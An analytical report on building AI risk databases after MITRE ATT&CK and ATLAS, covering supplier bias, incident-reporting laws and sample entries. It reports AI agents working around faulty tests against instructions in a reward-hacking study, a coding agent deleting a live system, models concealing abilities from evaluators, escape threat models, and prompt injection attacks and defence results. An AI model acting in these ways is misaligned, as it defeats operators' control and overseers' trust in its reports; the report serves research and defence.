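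The three researchers acknowledge that independent centres are themselves biased towards civil society, and that counting reports can't establish why companies leave things out. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, so he has an interest in showing that independent reporting is needed. Some companies may stay silent about activists to protect them, or because they have no activist clients, but the commercial record would still be incomplete.

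The missing reports probably haven't kept many techniques out of ATT&CK, which already covers ordinary phishing. The gaps are more likely to mislead readers about whom a group attacks and how. Measures based on the share of known attackers who use a technique, such as Rahman and Williams's, are also biased by the companies' preference for unusual methods and famous groups.

### What suppliers gain

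A vendor gains most from documenting a threat that its product can stop. Trend Micro, a security company, announced that MITRE had accepted its case study of an attack on an AI system's development pipeline, and presented the news alongside its risk management product. It noted that ATLAS had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. A company with nothing to sell against an attack has less reason to spend weeks writing a case study of it. Trend Micro's case study may still be excellent, and other defenders can use it for free.

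Academic researchers and red teams are rewarded mainly for novelty. A conference is more likely to accept a paper on a new attack than a third demonstration of an old one, even though the latter might do more to show whether an attack works outside the laboratory. A catalogue that depends on their work will tend to have many entries supported by only one experiment each.

Sponsors can pay for work that neither group would do unprompted, but they start with their own problems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense is a privately funded non-profit. The 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank for their contributions to expanding ATLAS include five banks, several security companies, a hospital operator and Microsoft. All of them have good reason to worry about attacks on company chatbots. A housing charity or a trade union might have prioritized a different problem, such as automated systems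 that wrongly reject people, though that falls outside ATLAS's scope.

### The company behind the agent techniques

MITRE's work with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, shows that commercial contributors can be useful. Zenity published an open-source matrix of attacks on generative AI in October 2024, and MITRE incorporated part of it in early 2025. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* reported eight new techniques, four sub-techniques and a case study. In the case study, an attacker tricks Microsoft's Copilot assistant into giving an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the employee sends the payment to the attacker.

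In September 2025, MITRE added a larger batch of 15 techniques and sub-techniques. Zenity lists 14 of them, all for attacks on AI agents. In one, the attacker plants false information in an agent's memory to affect later conversations. In another, the attacker gets an agent to send out private data with its own tools, for instance by writing an email. Zenity helped add five more techniques in early 2026, including AI Agent Clickbait, in which a web page lures an AI browser into an action such as copying and running malicious code.

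Zenity's researchers work full time on attacks against AI agents, and they published the original matrix for anyone to check and extend. Defenders got descriptions of these attacks sooner than if MITRE had waited for its own staff to study agents or for enough victims to come forward.

Assuming MITRE kept all the entries from both batches, 26 of the 112 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS in September 2025, or 23%, came through MITRE's work with one company. This could bias the balance of the catalogue, because kinds of attack without such an active supplier may have fewer entries even if they are just as dangerous.

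The balance also matters commercially. In an article on its contributions, Zenity (2026) writes that alignment with frameworks such as ATLAS is becoming "a procurement signal". It suggests that organisations measure the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques that their monitoring covers. A product that detected only the 26 techniques would have covered 23% of the September catalogue. Each new agent technique would raise this percentage for companies that specialise in agents and lower it for others.

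Readers should be able to see where Zenity's techniques came from, even though nothing suggests that they are unrealistic or that MITRE accepted them as a favour. MITRE credited Zenity in its release notes, but in the July data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), entries such as Acquire Public AI Artifacts give dates, platforms and an evidence level without naming a contributor. ATT&CK's website names contributors on the pages for individual techniques. ATLAS could do the same and also state whether the contributor sells a related product.

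### When flaws become cheap to find

Suppliers can also change a catalogue by sending far more entries. Records in CVE, a catalogue of flaws in particular products, come from numbering authorities, usually the product's maker or a security research organisation. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for 2026 by 13 November, while the tracker CVE.ICU counted 97,664 the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

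The growth was fastest in the autumn. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 17,223 records for November 2026, nearly six times as many as in November 2025, which was an unusually quiet month. Dontje's *There's only so much code* (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly advisories rose from an average of about 100 before June to 1,415 in October.

Attackers haven't exploited the new flaws at the same rate. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws newly known to be exploited with the number published in the same period. The table combines these figures with Epoch AI's monthly counts.

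| | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded | 24,211 | 34,903 | +44% |
| Flaws newly known to be exploited | About 450 | 495 | +10% |
| Second figure as a share of the first | 1.9% | 1.4% | |

Cornelißen reports that the share was still about 1.4% in November. Flaws found with AI didn't seem more dangerous than others, since attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify.

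The number of exploited flaws can grow even when their share of all recorded flaws is stable or falling. If recorded flaws double and the exploited share stays at 1.4%, exploited flaws double too. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's finding that the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100%. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so the figure for 2026 may rise. VulnCheck sells help in deciding which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if customers believe that most can wait, while Google sells security services and benefits if they believe the opposite.

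The share of recorded flaws that are exploited also depends on who may file a record. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, does not calculate this share because the number of records grew partly when the CVE Program let more organisations issue them. Linux's developers became a numbering authority in February 2024 and then, according to Epoch AI, assigned records to thousands of bug fixes. The number of records rose because the developers had started recording fixes they used to leave out, not because Linux had become less secure.

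Something similar happened with WordPress, software that runs many websites. Three WordPress security companies began to file many more records for its add-ons. Garrity links this to a large rise in exploited flaws from 2024. One of the companies, Patchstack, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, more than any other source. Website software made up a third of the total. Attackers certainly favour such software, but the catalogue's contributors also watch it unusually closely.

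Even a list of exploited flaws varies with who maintains it. VulnCheck set up vulnerable computers as bait and saw attackers try 61 of 495 flaws on them. CISA's official list of exploited flaws included only 12 of those 61.

### Sorting what machines find

When flaws become easier to find, the work shifts to checking and fixing them. Anthropic reported that its models had produced more than 23,000 findings under Project Glasswing. In his report on the first half of the year, Garrity traced 126 of them to published CVE records, one of which attackers had exploited. By 9 November, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 records. The remaining findings may be awaiting a patch, or may prove to be duplicates or harmless. Garrity takes the slow progress as a sign of hype, but one would equally expect it if a few volunteers maintain much of the affected software.

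*CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (CVE Program, 2026) records concern among the people who run catalogues about how the number of reports was changing their work. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the forum, which the CVE Program held in July 2026. Some of what catalogue staff have to sort is worthless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck's staff reviewed more than 17,800 supposed demonstrations and analyses of exploits by mid-August. They most often rejected one because it contained no exploit code, and fakes written by AI had become common for flaws in the news.

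An AI risk database could face a worse version of this. Someone with a language model can produce thousands of plausible risk descriptions in an afternoon. The MIT repository admits any risk that appears in a suitable published framework, so its rule wouldn't keep these out once a framework included them. A curator can test exploit code by running it, but has no such quick test for the claim that AI will weaken democratic institutions, and no list of exploited risks to compare it with.

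### Who knows about AI incidents

The company that runs an AI model often has the best evidence of what goes wrong with it. Anthropic could classify the activity of the accounts it banned because it had records of what the users did. Developers also test models before release and may see dangerous behaviour that never reaches the public. To find out how often a safeguard failed, an outsider usually has to ask the company that built it.

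Developers have reasons to withhold some findings and publicize others. Evidence of a serious failure can delay a product, bring lawsuits or lead to stricter laws. But evidence that a model is alarmingly good at hacking can advertise its capabilities, much as a dramatic threat report advertises a security company. A database that relied on developers' voluntary reports might therefore contain many reports of dangerous abilities but few of embarrassing mistakes.

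Public incident collections, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, rely heavily on the press. Journalists can expose what companies would prefer to hide, but they too favour striking events with identifiable victims. A faked video of a politician will attract dozens of articles, but the press may never hear about a benefits office's software that rejects slightly too many applicants, because each person rejected may think the decision was correct.

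Some AI risks have no incidents to report yet and no customers asking for tools against them. For example, AI could let a small group take control of a country, or people could gradually lose the ability to check the systems they depend on. Entries for such risks come mainly from academics, charities and governments, so the attention each risk gets depends on what those groups choose to fund and study.

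### What developers have to report

Laws that require developers to report incidents could supply some of the missing evidence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

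The law covers few developers. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* gives thresholds of 10^26 computing operations for training a model and $500 million in yearly revenue. The law's text requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large ones have duties such as submitting summaries of catastrophic risk assessments.

The law also covers few incidents. They include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly harmful advice would probably not qualify. CalMatters (2025) points out that the law also doesn't apply to governments' use of AI to score people, which can lead to a refusal of services or an accusation of fraud.

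The public will not see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law, as are the summaries of risk assessments. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety or security.

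Even full access would leave a database with gaps. The state's reporting form must cover the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short description of it and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the form to cover which safeguards were in place or how they failed.

The European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish them. The Act also has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. That duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems.

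New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Governments may soon know much more about AI incidents than they did in 2025, but little of that information may reach the people who maintain public databases.

### Getting the missing entries

Anonymous sharing addresses the fear of embarrassment. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976, and publishes them with the names removed. MITRE's AI incident-sharing scheme takes a similar approach. It grew out of a 2024 programme supported by 16 member organisations (Sundar, 2025, *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*).

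Anonymity is harder to provide when only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Readers could often guess which developer had reported a failure, particularly if the entry described the model in useful detail. If the maintainers removed those details, other developers might not be able to tell whether their own models had the same weakness. One compromise is to share the full report with other developers and independent researchers immediately, and publish a shorter version later.

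Independent curators can look where companies have no customers, as Citizen Lab did. Their main problem is money. The 71 independent reports in the study of civil society were about a tenth of the total. A security specialist quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's coverage of that study argues that companies can reasonably concentrate on what they know best, and that society should look to publicly funded organisations if it finds the result insufficient. Public funding brings its own pressures, since a government agency may be slow to list harms that its own government causes.

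Making it easier for anyone to contribute will help less than it might seem, because researching an entry takes more work than submitting it. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new process for proposing techniques, mitigations and case studies to ATLAS. The process makes submission easier, but a company that can pay for the research from its marketing budget will still submit more than a volunteer.

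Maintainers could instead pay for research on entries that nobody has offered. They would list the threats they consider severe, check which have no recent evidence or evidence from only one supplier, and commission work on those. Paying for a careful search would also make an empty field more informative. If three teams with no product to sell spent a month looking for a defence against a threat and found none, the entry could record that, along with who paid them.

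## Do the assumptions behind cyber threat matrices hold for AI risks?

Better-researched entries would improve an AI risk database, but they wouldn't show that it should look like ATT&CK. The usual case for copying ATT&CK is an analogy: it helped cyber defenders, so people who worry about AI risks need the same. The first half is plausible, although there is more evidence that defenders use ATT&CK than that they suffer fewer break-ins because of it. The second half follows only if AI risks share the features that make a matrix useful against hackers. The analogy assumes at least five:

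1. Harm comes from an adversary whose actions a catalogue can list.
2. Incidents recur and people see them, so past incidents are a guide to priorities.
3. The danger lies in separate techniques.
4. Some defender can act on an entry.
5. Defenders can test a defence before they need it.

AI risks are too varied for a single answer. In an attack on an AI system, someone might trick a company's chatbot into revealing customer records. In misuse, someone uses a working AI system to do harm, for instance to write malicious software. Unintended model behaviour can cause harm without anyone meaning it to, as when an AI agent deletes files its owner asked it to sort. Diffuse social harm affects many people slightly, as it would if students who relied on chatbots learned a little less each year.

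### Harm without an adversary

ATT&CK sorts techniques by what the attacker wants. The November 2026 draft of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Maia Hamin, similarly sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. This works well when someone tricks a chatbot, because a company can work out what to protect once it knows what the attacker wants.

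ATT&CK's columns represent an attacker's goals, so they work less well for incidents without an attacker. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) reports that the agent decided the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed human error, specifically misconfigured access permissions. In both accounts, nobody intended an outage, so the event doesn't fit naturally into any ATT&CK column. MITRE classifies deletion as Impact if the aim is to destroy data, but this agent was trying to fix a bug.

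Even when there is an attacker, their goals may not explain everything that happens. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* describes an intruder who used commercial AI to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and a municipal water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. The intruder's prompts didn't mention industrial control systems, but the AI found an adjacent network of industrial equipment. Dragos sells security for such equipment, so it has a reason to stress this detail. If the account is right, a list of the intruder's goals would have left out a potentially dangerous part of the attack.

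One answer is to treat the AI system as the adversary. Bollinger and colleagues do this for an imagined agent that escapes its original environment and acquires resources. They profile it with a model that analysts normally apply to human intruders, and believe they are the first to do so formally. Such a profile may help a defender decide what to look for, but a catalogue of AI risks doesn't need to assume an adversary. Engineers have long listed how brakes and valves fail, although these parts have no goals. An entry could likewise record that an agent deleted a live system without saying what the agent was trying to achieve.

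That answer fails when the important change is in the people using the agent. Bollinger and colleagues, who also interviewed 14 experts, find that as agents prove useful, their operators check the work less carefully and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. This can happen even if the agent's behavior stays the same. They write that no existing technical framework addresses this side of the problem.

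### How far the past is a guide

Hackers are fairly predictable, so a company that prepares for the techniques they used last year is also preparing for most of those they will use next year. In a talk listed on MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years, and that new technology and uneven visibility only make it look as if they have changed. AI has so far made attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the familiar methods, according to research summarised in THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026).

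There are fewer past attacks on AI systems to learn from. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, ranks prompt injection as the most serious risk to applications built on language models, despite a limited number of incidents (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The ranking is reasonable if companies keep giving AI systems more access. A trick that made a chatbot say something rude last year could make an agent send a payment next year, and a count of last year's incidents would not show that increase in potential harm.

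The most severe risks may have no past cases at all. Bollinger and colleagues couldn't check their methods against real cases of AI systems escaping human control, because nobody has confirmed one. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. If a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 35% chance of going ten years without one. A lack of cases with today's models would also be weak evidence that much more capable ones are safe.

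Smaller incidents can partly fill the gap, much as near misses do in aviation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs an observatory that searches publicly shared conversations with AI systems for signs of deception and other worrying behaviour. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it has documented hundreds of incidents. Nobody yet knows how well these incidents predict more serious ones, and the count also depends on how many users post their conversations.

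People disagree most about admitting only what has happened when the risks are severe and have no precedent. A strict evidence rule keeps speculation out. Without one, vivid scenarios compete for attention with harms that have victims. Someone who imagines a catastrophe can keep raising its severity until it outranks every recorded harm, and no incident can prove them wrong. But the rule can also exclude the most important risks. Bollinger and colleagues warn that a loss of control may be irreversible, in which case the first incident to satisfy the rule would come too late to be useful.

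The strictness of the rule should therefore depend on how much harm the first incident would do. Maintainers of a database of chatbot errors can wait for an incident, but those who cover irreversible harm can't and need some other check on speculation, such as requiring a written argument whose steps outsiders can dispute.

### Techniques and the way an attacker combines them

Anthropic's study of misuse gives the best evidence on whether the danger lies in separate techniques. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarised what each of the 832 banned accounts had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. All 13,873 resulting observations fitted existing entries, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

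Most users wanted help with preparation. The most common request, from 560 accounts (67%), was for malicious software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The median account used 16 techniques.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model and the way of accessing it could help, and up to 30 on the actual or possible consequences. Guru and colleagues add these parts instead of multiplying them, because multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score shows how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the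 study period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the rise.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. The extreme case is GTG-1002, an espionage group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, which scored 100 and used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more.

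Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high score to the software it built around Claude, which let the model use hacking tools and continue from one step to the next. The model broke in through a flaw in a public web server, collected keys and passwords, used them to move through the victim's cloud systems and prepared the stolen data for download. A person directed the final download. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, against about 30 targets, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. ATT&CK had an entry for each of these steps but none for an AI system that chose and connected them.

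Suppose a company needs two hours to respond to an alert. If a human intruder takes a day to get from the first alert to the customer files, the company can stop the theft. An AI agent that follows the same path in twenty minutes will have the files before anyone responds. Both intruders use the same techniques, so the company's detection coverage is the same in both cases.

The study's perfect match with ATT&CK is weaker evidence of ATT&CK's coverage than it seems. Anthropic chose accounts that it could map, so it was less likely to include one that did something ATT&CK doesn't describe. The analysts also looked only for techniques, so they would have missed anything else.

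The evidence about orchestration is also limited, because it rests largely on one group, GTG-1002. That group broke into government systems in several countries, so it would have received many points for consequences however it had organised the work. Some individual techniques were also informative. Accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored 10.5 points higher on average than the rest, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted risk nearly as well.

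There is a good argument that ATT&CK doesn't need an entry for orchestration. Human teams have always planned and combined their steps, and MITRE never listed that coordination as a technique. The security blog Hermes Codex reports MITRE's view that AI changes the scale and tools of an attack but not the attacker's aims. On this view, autonomy describes a whole attack, so it doesn't belong in a single cell of the matrix.

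But defenders still need a record that AI agents carried out an attack. As of August 2026, MITRE's page on the GTG-1002 campaign listed 26 techniques and sub-techniques. The page's introduction explains that AI agents did the work with minimal human involvement, but a security team that loaded only the list of techniques into its software would lose that fact. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the matrix, and in June they were discussing the idea with MITRE.

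### What version 20 added

Version 20 came out four months later, with nine more enterprise entries than version 19. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks three techniques as new: Direct Prompt Injection, Indirect Prompt Injection and Anti-Automation Evasion. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) also lists the removal of data by AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords, which let a program into an account without the usual second proof of identity. The other four additions seem to be sub-techniques of Anti-Automation Evasion and of two older techniques.

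The prompt injection entries are useful because they bring attacks on AI systems into the catalogue that ordinary security teams already use, so a team no longer has to consult ATLAS to name them. But none of the additions appears to cover an agent that runs an attack from start to finish, so the gap that Guru and colleagues described in the list of techniques seems to remain. MITRE has recorded more attacks of this kind, including the Mexican one, as campaigns, so readers can learn about autonomous operations from the case histories.

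### Who can act on an entry

An ATT&CK entry is most useful to someone who runs a network, but some of the entries about AI describe activity outside that network. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services*, for example, covers attackers who ask a chatbot for information about a target. It cites APT42, which used language models to find official email addresses, and Kimsuky, which used them to identify think tanks and experts to target. MITRE lists the technique under Pre-compromise, with the usual note that defenders can't easily mitigate it, and MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) advises concentrating on later stages, such as the break-in.

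Anthropic, which runs the chatbot, is in a much better position to defend against the attacker than the think tank reading the entry, because it can see the questions and ban the account. Guru and colleagues say it also immediately blocks some requests to its most capable models, such as those for ransomware, and has a programme that lets approved defenders continue work that would look suspicious from a stranger. If the attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, there may be no company that can notice.

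Prompt injection is hard to defend against because no patch has closed the flaw, according to Tech Times' *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026). When MITRE added prompt injection to the enterprise matrix, the number of mitigations stayed at 44. Older measures still apply, such as limiting what an AI assistant is allowed to do.

Assigning a task is much harder when the harm comes from thousands of separate decisions. Suppose many employers replace junior staff with AI, and ten years later there are too few experienced people to check its work. Each employer may have acted sensibly, and one that kept training juniors might have lost them to competitors. A database entry that named "society" as the defender would give nobody a task. An entry could still be useful to a legislator if it proposed that the government pay for training.

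### Testing a defence in time

Security teams can run a known attack, change a setting and run it again. They can do much the same with prompt injection. Cunningham writes that MITRE plans to connect its scripts for these attacks to Caldera, its software for automated attack simulation. A company could then attack its own chatbot hundreds of times before releasing it to customers, and again after each change to the model.

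Such tests are less informative about how an AI system will behave in a real workplace. Bollinger and colleagues regard the gap between evaluation and deployment as the central problem in detecting a loss of control. An installed system has to work with old software that nobody tested it against and with operators who don't fully understand it. The coding agent that deleted a live system might have passed many tests on isolated bugs.

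An AI system could also mislead the people evaluating it, for example by concealing what it can do. Bollinger and colleagues include signs of concealment among their 12 observable traces, and rate them as highly valuable but only moderately feasible to monitor. ATT&CK and ATLAS describe what an adversary does to somebody's systems, so neither has an obvious place for a system that misleads its evaluators. The closest entry in ATT&CK is probably Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion, in which malicious software behaves harmlessly if it detects that an analyst is studying it. But an attacker designed that software to deceive, and the analyst already suspects it. The evaluators of an AI model may be its own developers, who use the result to decide whether to release it. If the model can mislead them, a successful test of their safeguards is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

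Developers can reduce the problem by releasing a system to a few users first and watching what it does. This works if early failures are small enough to recover from, so it suits a faulty coding assistant better than a system whose first serious failure could cause irreversible harm.

### Four kinds of risk against five premises

The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of AI risk. The answers would differ for particular cases.

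| Premise | Attacks on AI systems | Misuse of AI | Unintended model behaviour | Diffuse social harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary whose actions a catalogue can list | Yes | Mostly | Actions, but usually no adversary | No |
| Incidents recur and people see them | Partly | Yes for common crimes, no for the worst cases | Yes for small failures, no for the worst cases | Often too gradual to see |
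| The danger lies in separate techniques | Mostly | Less so as AI agents take over more steps | Partly | No |
| Some defender can act on an entry | Yes, though seldom with a complete fix | Often the developer, not the victim | Yes, the developer or the operator | Seldom one defender alone |
| Defenders can test a defence first | Yes | For some attacks | Partly | Only slowly |

Of all AI risks, attacks on AI systems come closest to meeting the assumptions behind cyber threat matrices. The main problem is the short record of incidents, which researchers can partly make up for by demonstrating the attacks. MITRE therefore had good reason to give ATLAS the same structure as ATT&CK.

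Whether the assumptions hold for misuse depends on the crime. Hackers and fraudsters who use AI leave many cases that developers can study, as Anthropic did. Someone who used AI to help make a biological weapon might leave only one case, and nobody can safely rehearse the whole attack. A list of techniques is also less informative about an attack that an AI agent carries out at a speed defenders can't match.

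Unintended behaviour is more like an industrial accident than a burglary. A database could record what the system did, what permissions it had and which check failed, without looking for a motive. Those records would be useful to other companies with similar systems. But a long list of deleted files and wrong answers might be little help in anticipating harm from a more capable system that behaved well until it had the means to do something worse.

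The assumptions behind cyber threat matrices fit diffuse social harm worst. If chatbots make students learn less, there is no attacker and no specific date when the harm happened, and a teacher who sees one weak essay can't tell whether a chatbot is responsible. Researchers could compare schools that adopt chatbots with similar schools that wait a year, though the chatbots would have changed before the results came in. Epidemiologists linked smoking to lung cancer in a similar way, by comparing large groups of people over many years.

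## Three AI risks written as database entries

A database that covers both hackers and slow social change can't use ATT&CK's columns for every risk, but its maintainers can record the same basic facts about each one. The proposed format below has seven fields, each responding to a failure in an existing catalogue. None of the main AI risk databases has all seven, and nobody has tried them together.

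| Field | What curators record | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence level | Argued for, shown in research, demonstrated on a realistic system, or occurred in a real incident | Readers assume that attackers use every technique in ATT&CK |
| Possible severity | The worst plausible harm, and whether anyone could undo it | A well-documented nuisance can outrank an undocumented catastrophe |
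| Mitigation status | None sought, sought and none found, proposed, tested with result, or not advisable | An empty field can have several meanings |
| Detection status | Whether anyone has shown that they can notice the problem, and under what conditions | One rule is enough for a product to "cover" a technique |
| Who could act | The people or organisations able to change the outcome | ATT&CK advises a think tank about questions that only a chatbot's developer can see |
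| Who supplied the entry | The contributor, and what they gain from it | ATLAS's data file hides how many techniques came through one vendor |
| Last review | When somebody last checked the other fields | A mapping can fall three years behind its catalogue |

The highest evidence level uses the word "occurred" because ATLAS's equivalent requires an attacker, and some AI incidents don't have one.

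### Prompt injection against AI agents

Prompt injection already happens outside the laboratory. Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that asked for their operating instructions and for data on the local machine. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the prompts were one of the company's measures against abuse, and the company says it will stop using them.

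Researchers at Google searched for prompt injections in a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. In April 2026 they reported that most of the injections were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete the user's files. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

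Curators must separate these cases from flaws that only researchers have exploited. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes flaws that a security company found in Microsoft and Salesforce agents. The entry classifies this as direct harm, although its AI-generated summary mentions no victim.

The evidence on defences is much better than it was a year ago, but the results depend heavily on the test. The table's general benchmark results are Anthropic's, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The browser and desktop figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and an earlier VentureBeat article.

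| Model and setting | Attempts | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, general benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, general benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general benchmark | 1 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general benchmark | Up to 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browser, no added safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
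| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 3.1% chance of success per attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate is about half that, presumably because every attempt fails in some scenarios, while attempts succeed quickly in others.

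The attacker's skill matters too. *AutoDojo* (2026) covers ten defences, five of which stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. Only one of those five still did so when the attacks adapted to the defence. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks written by people now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their own automated attacker still succeeded reliably, and did better when it used a more capable model. They had switched off Gemini's external protections, so their results apply to the model and not necessarily to Google's finished products.

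Checks outside the model seem to hold up better. The defence that survived in *AutoDojo* was Progent, a program that compares an agent's actions with a set of permissions. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time against agents with Progent, while attacks on undefended agents succeeded between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the application. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, whereas a filter on the model's output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But that test was about keeping secrets, and such a filter wouldn't stop an agent from sending a payment.

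Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case". One of his readers objected that the paper behind this claim is about jailbreaks and doesn't prove the claim. A curator should therefore record a complete fix as "sought and none found", which is true whether he or the reader is right.

| Field | Prompt injection against AI agents |
|---|---|
| Evidence level | Occurred in real incidents |
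| Possible severity | Ranges from a silly answer to stolen files or money, depending on what the agent may do |
| Mitigation status | Complete fix: sought and none found. Model training, added safeguards and outside checks: tested, with the results above |
| Detection status | Partial. Searches find known wording on public pages, with many false alarms |
| Who could act | The model's developer, and the company that sets the agent's permissions |
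| Who supplied the entry | Developers testing their own models, security companies and academics |
| Last review | December 2026 |

The row on suppliers needs some care even for a well-run public test. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who studied a large prompt injection competition, include employees of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, and British and American government institutes. Their involvement probably gave the competition better access to models, but it also means that companies with a stake in the results helped produce the study.

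### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, where one agent can see another break rules without consequences. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Each agent was one session with a model, and about 80% of the sessions used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

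Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was wrong, so correct code would fail. Agents had instructions to report a faulty test and not to work around it. An agent cheated if it worked around the test anyway, for instance by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, and 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat there went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, and team members with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases without it.

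Rejecting cheats seems to reduce their spread, but agents that see a rejected cheat still cheat far more often than agents working alone. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. In a direct comparison, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

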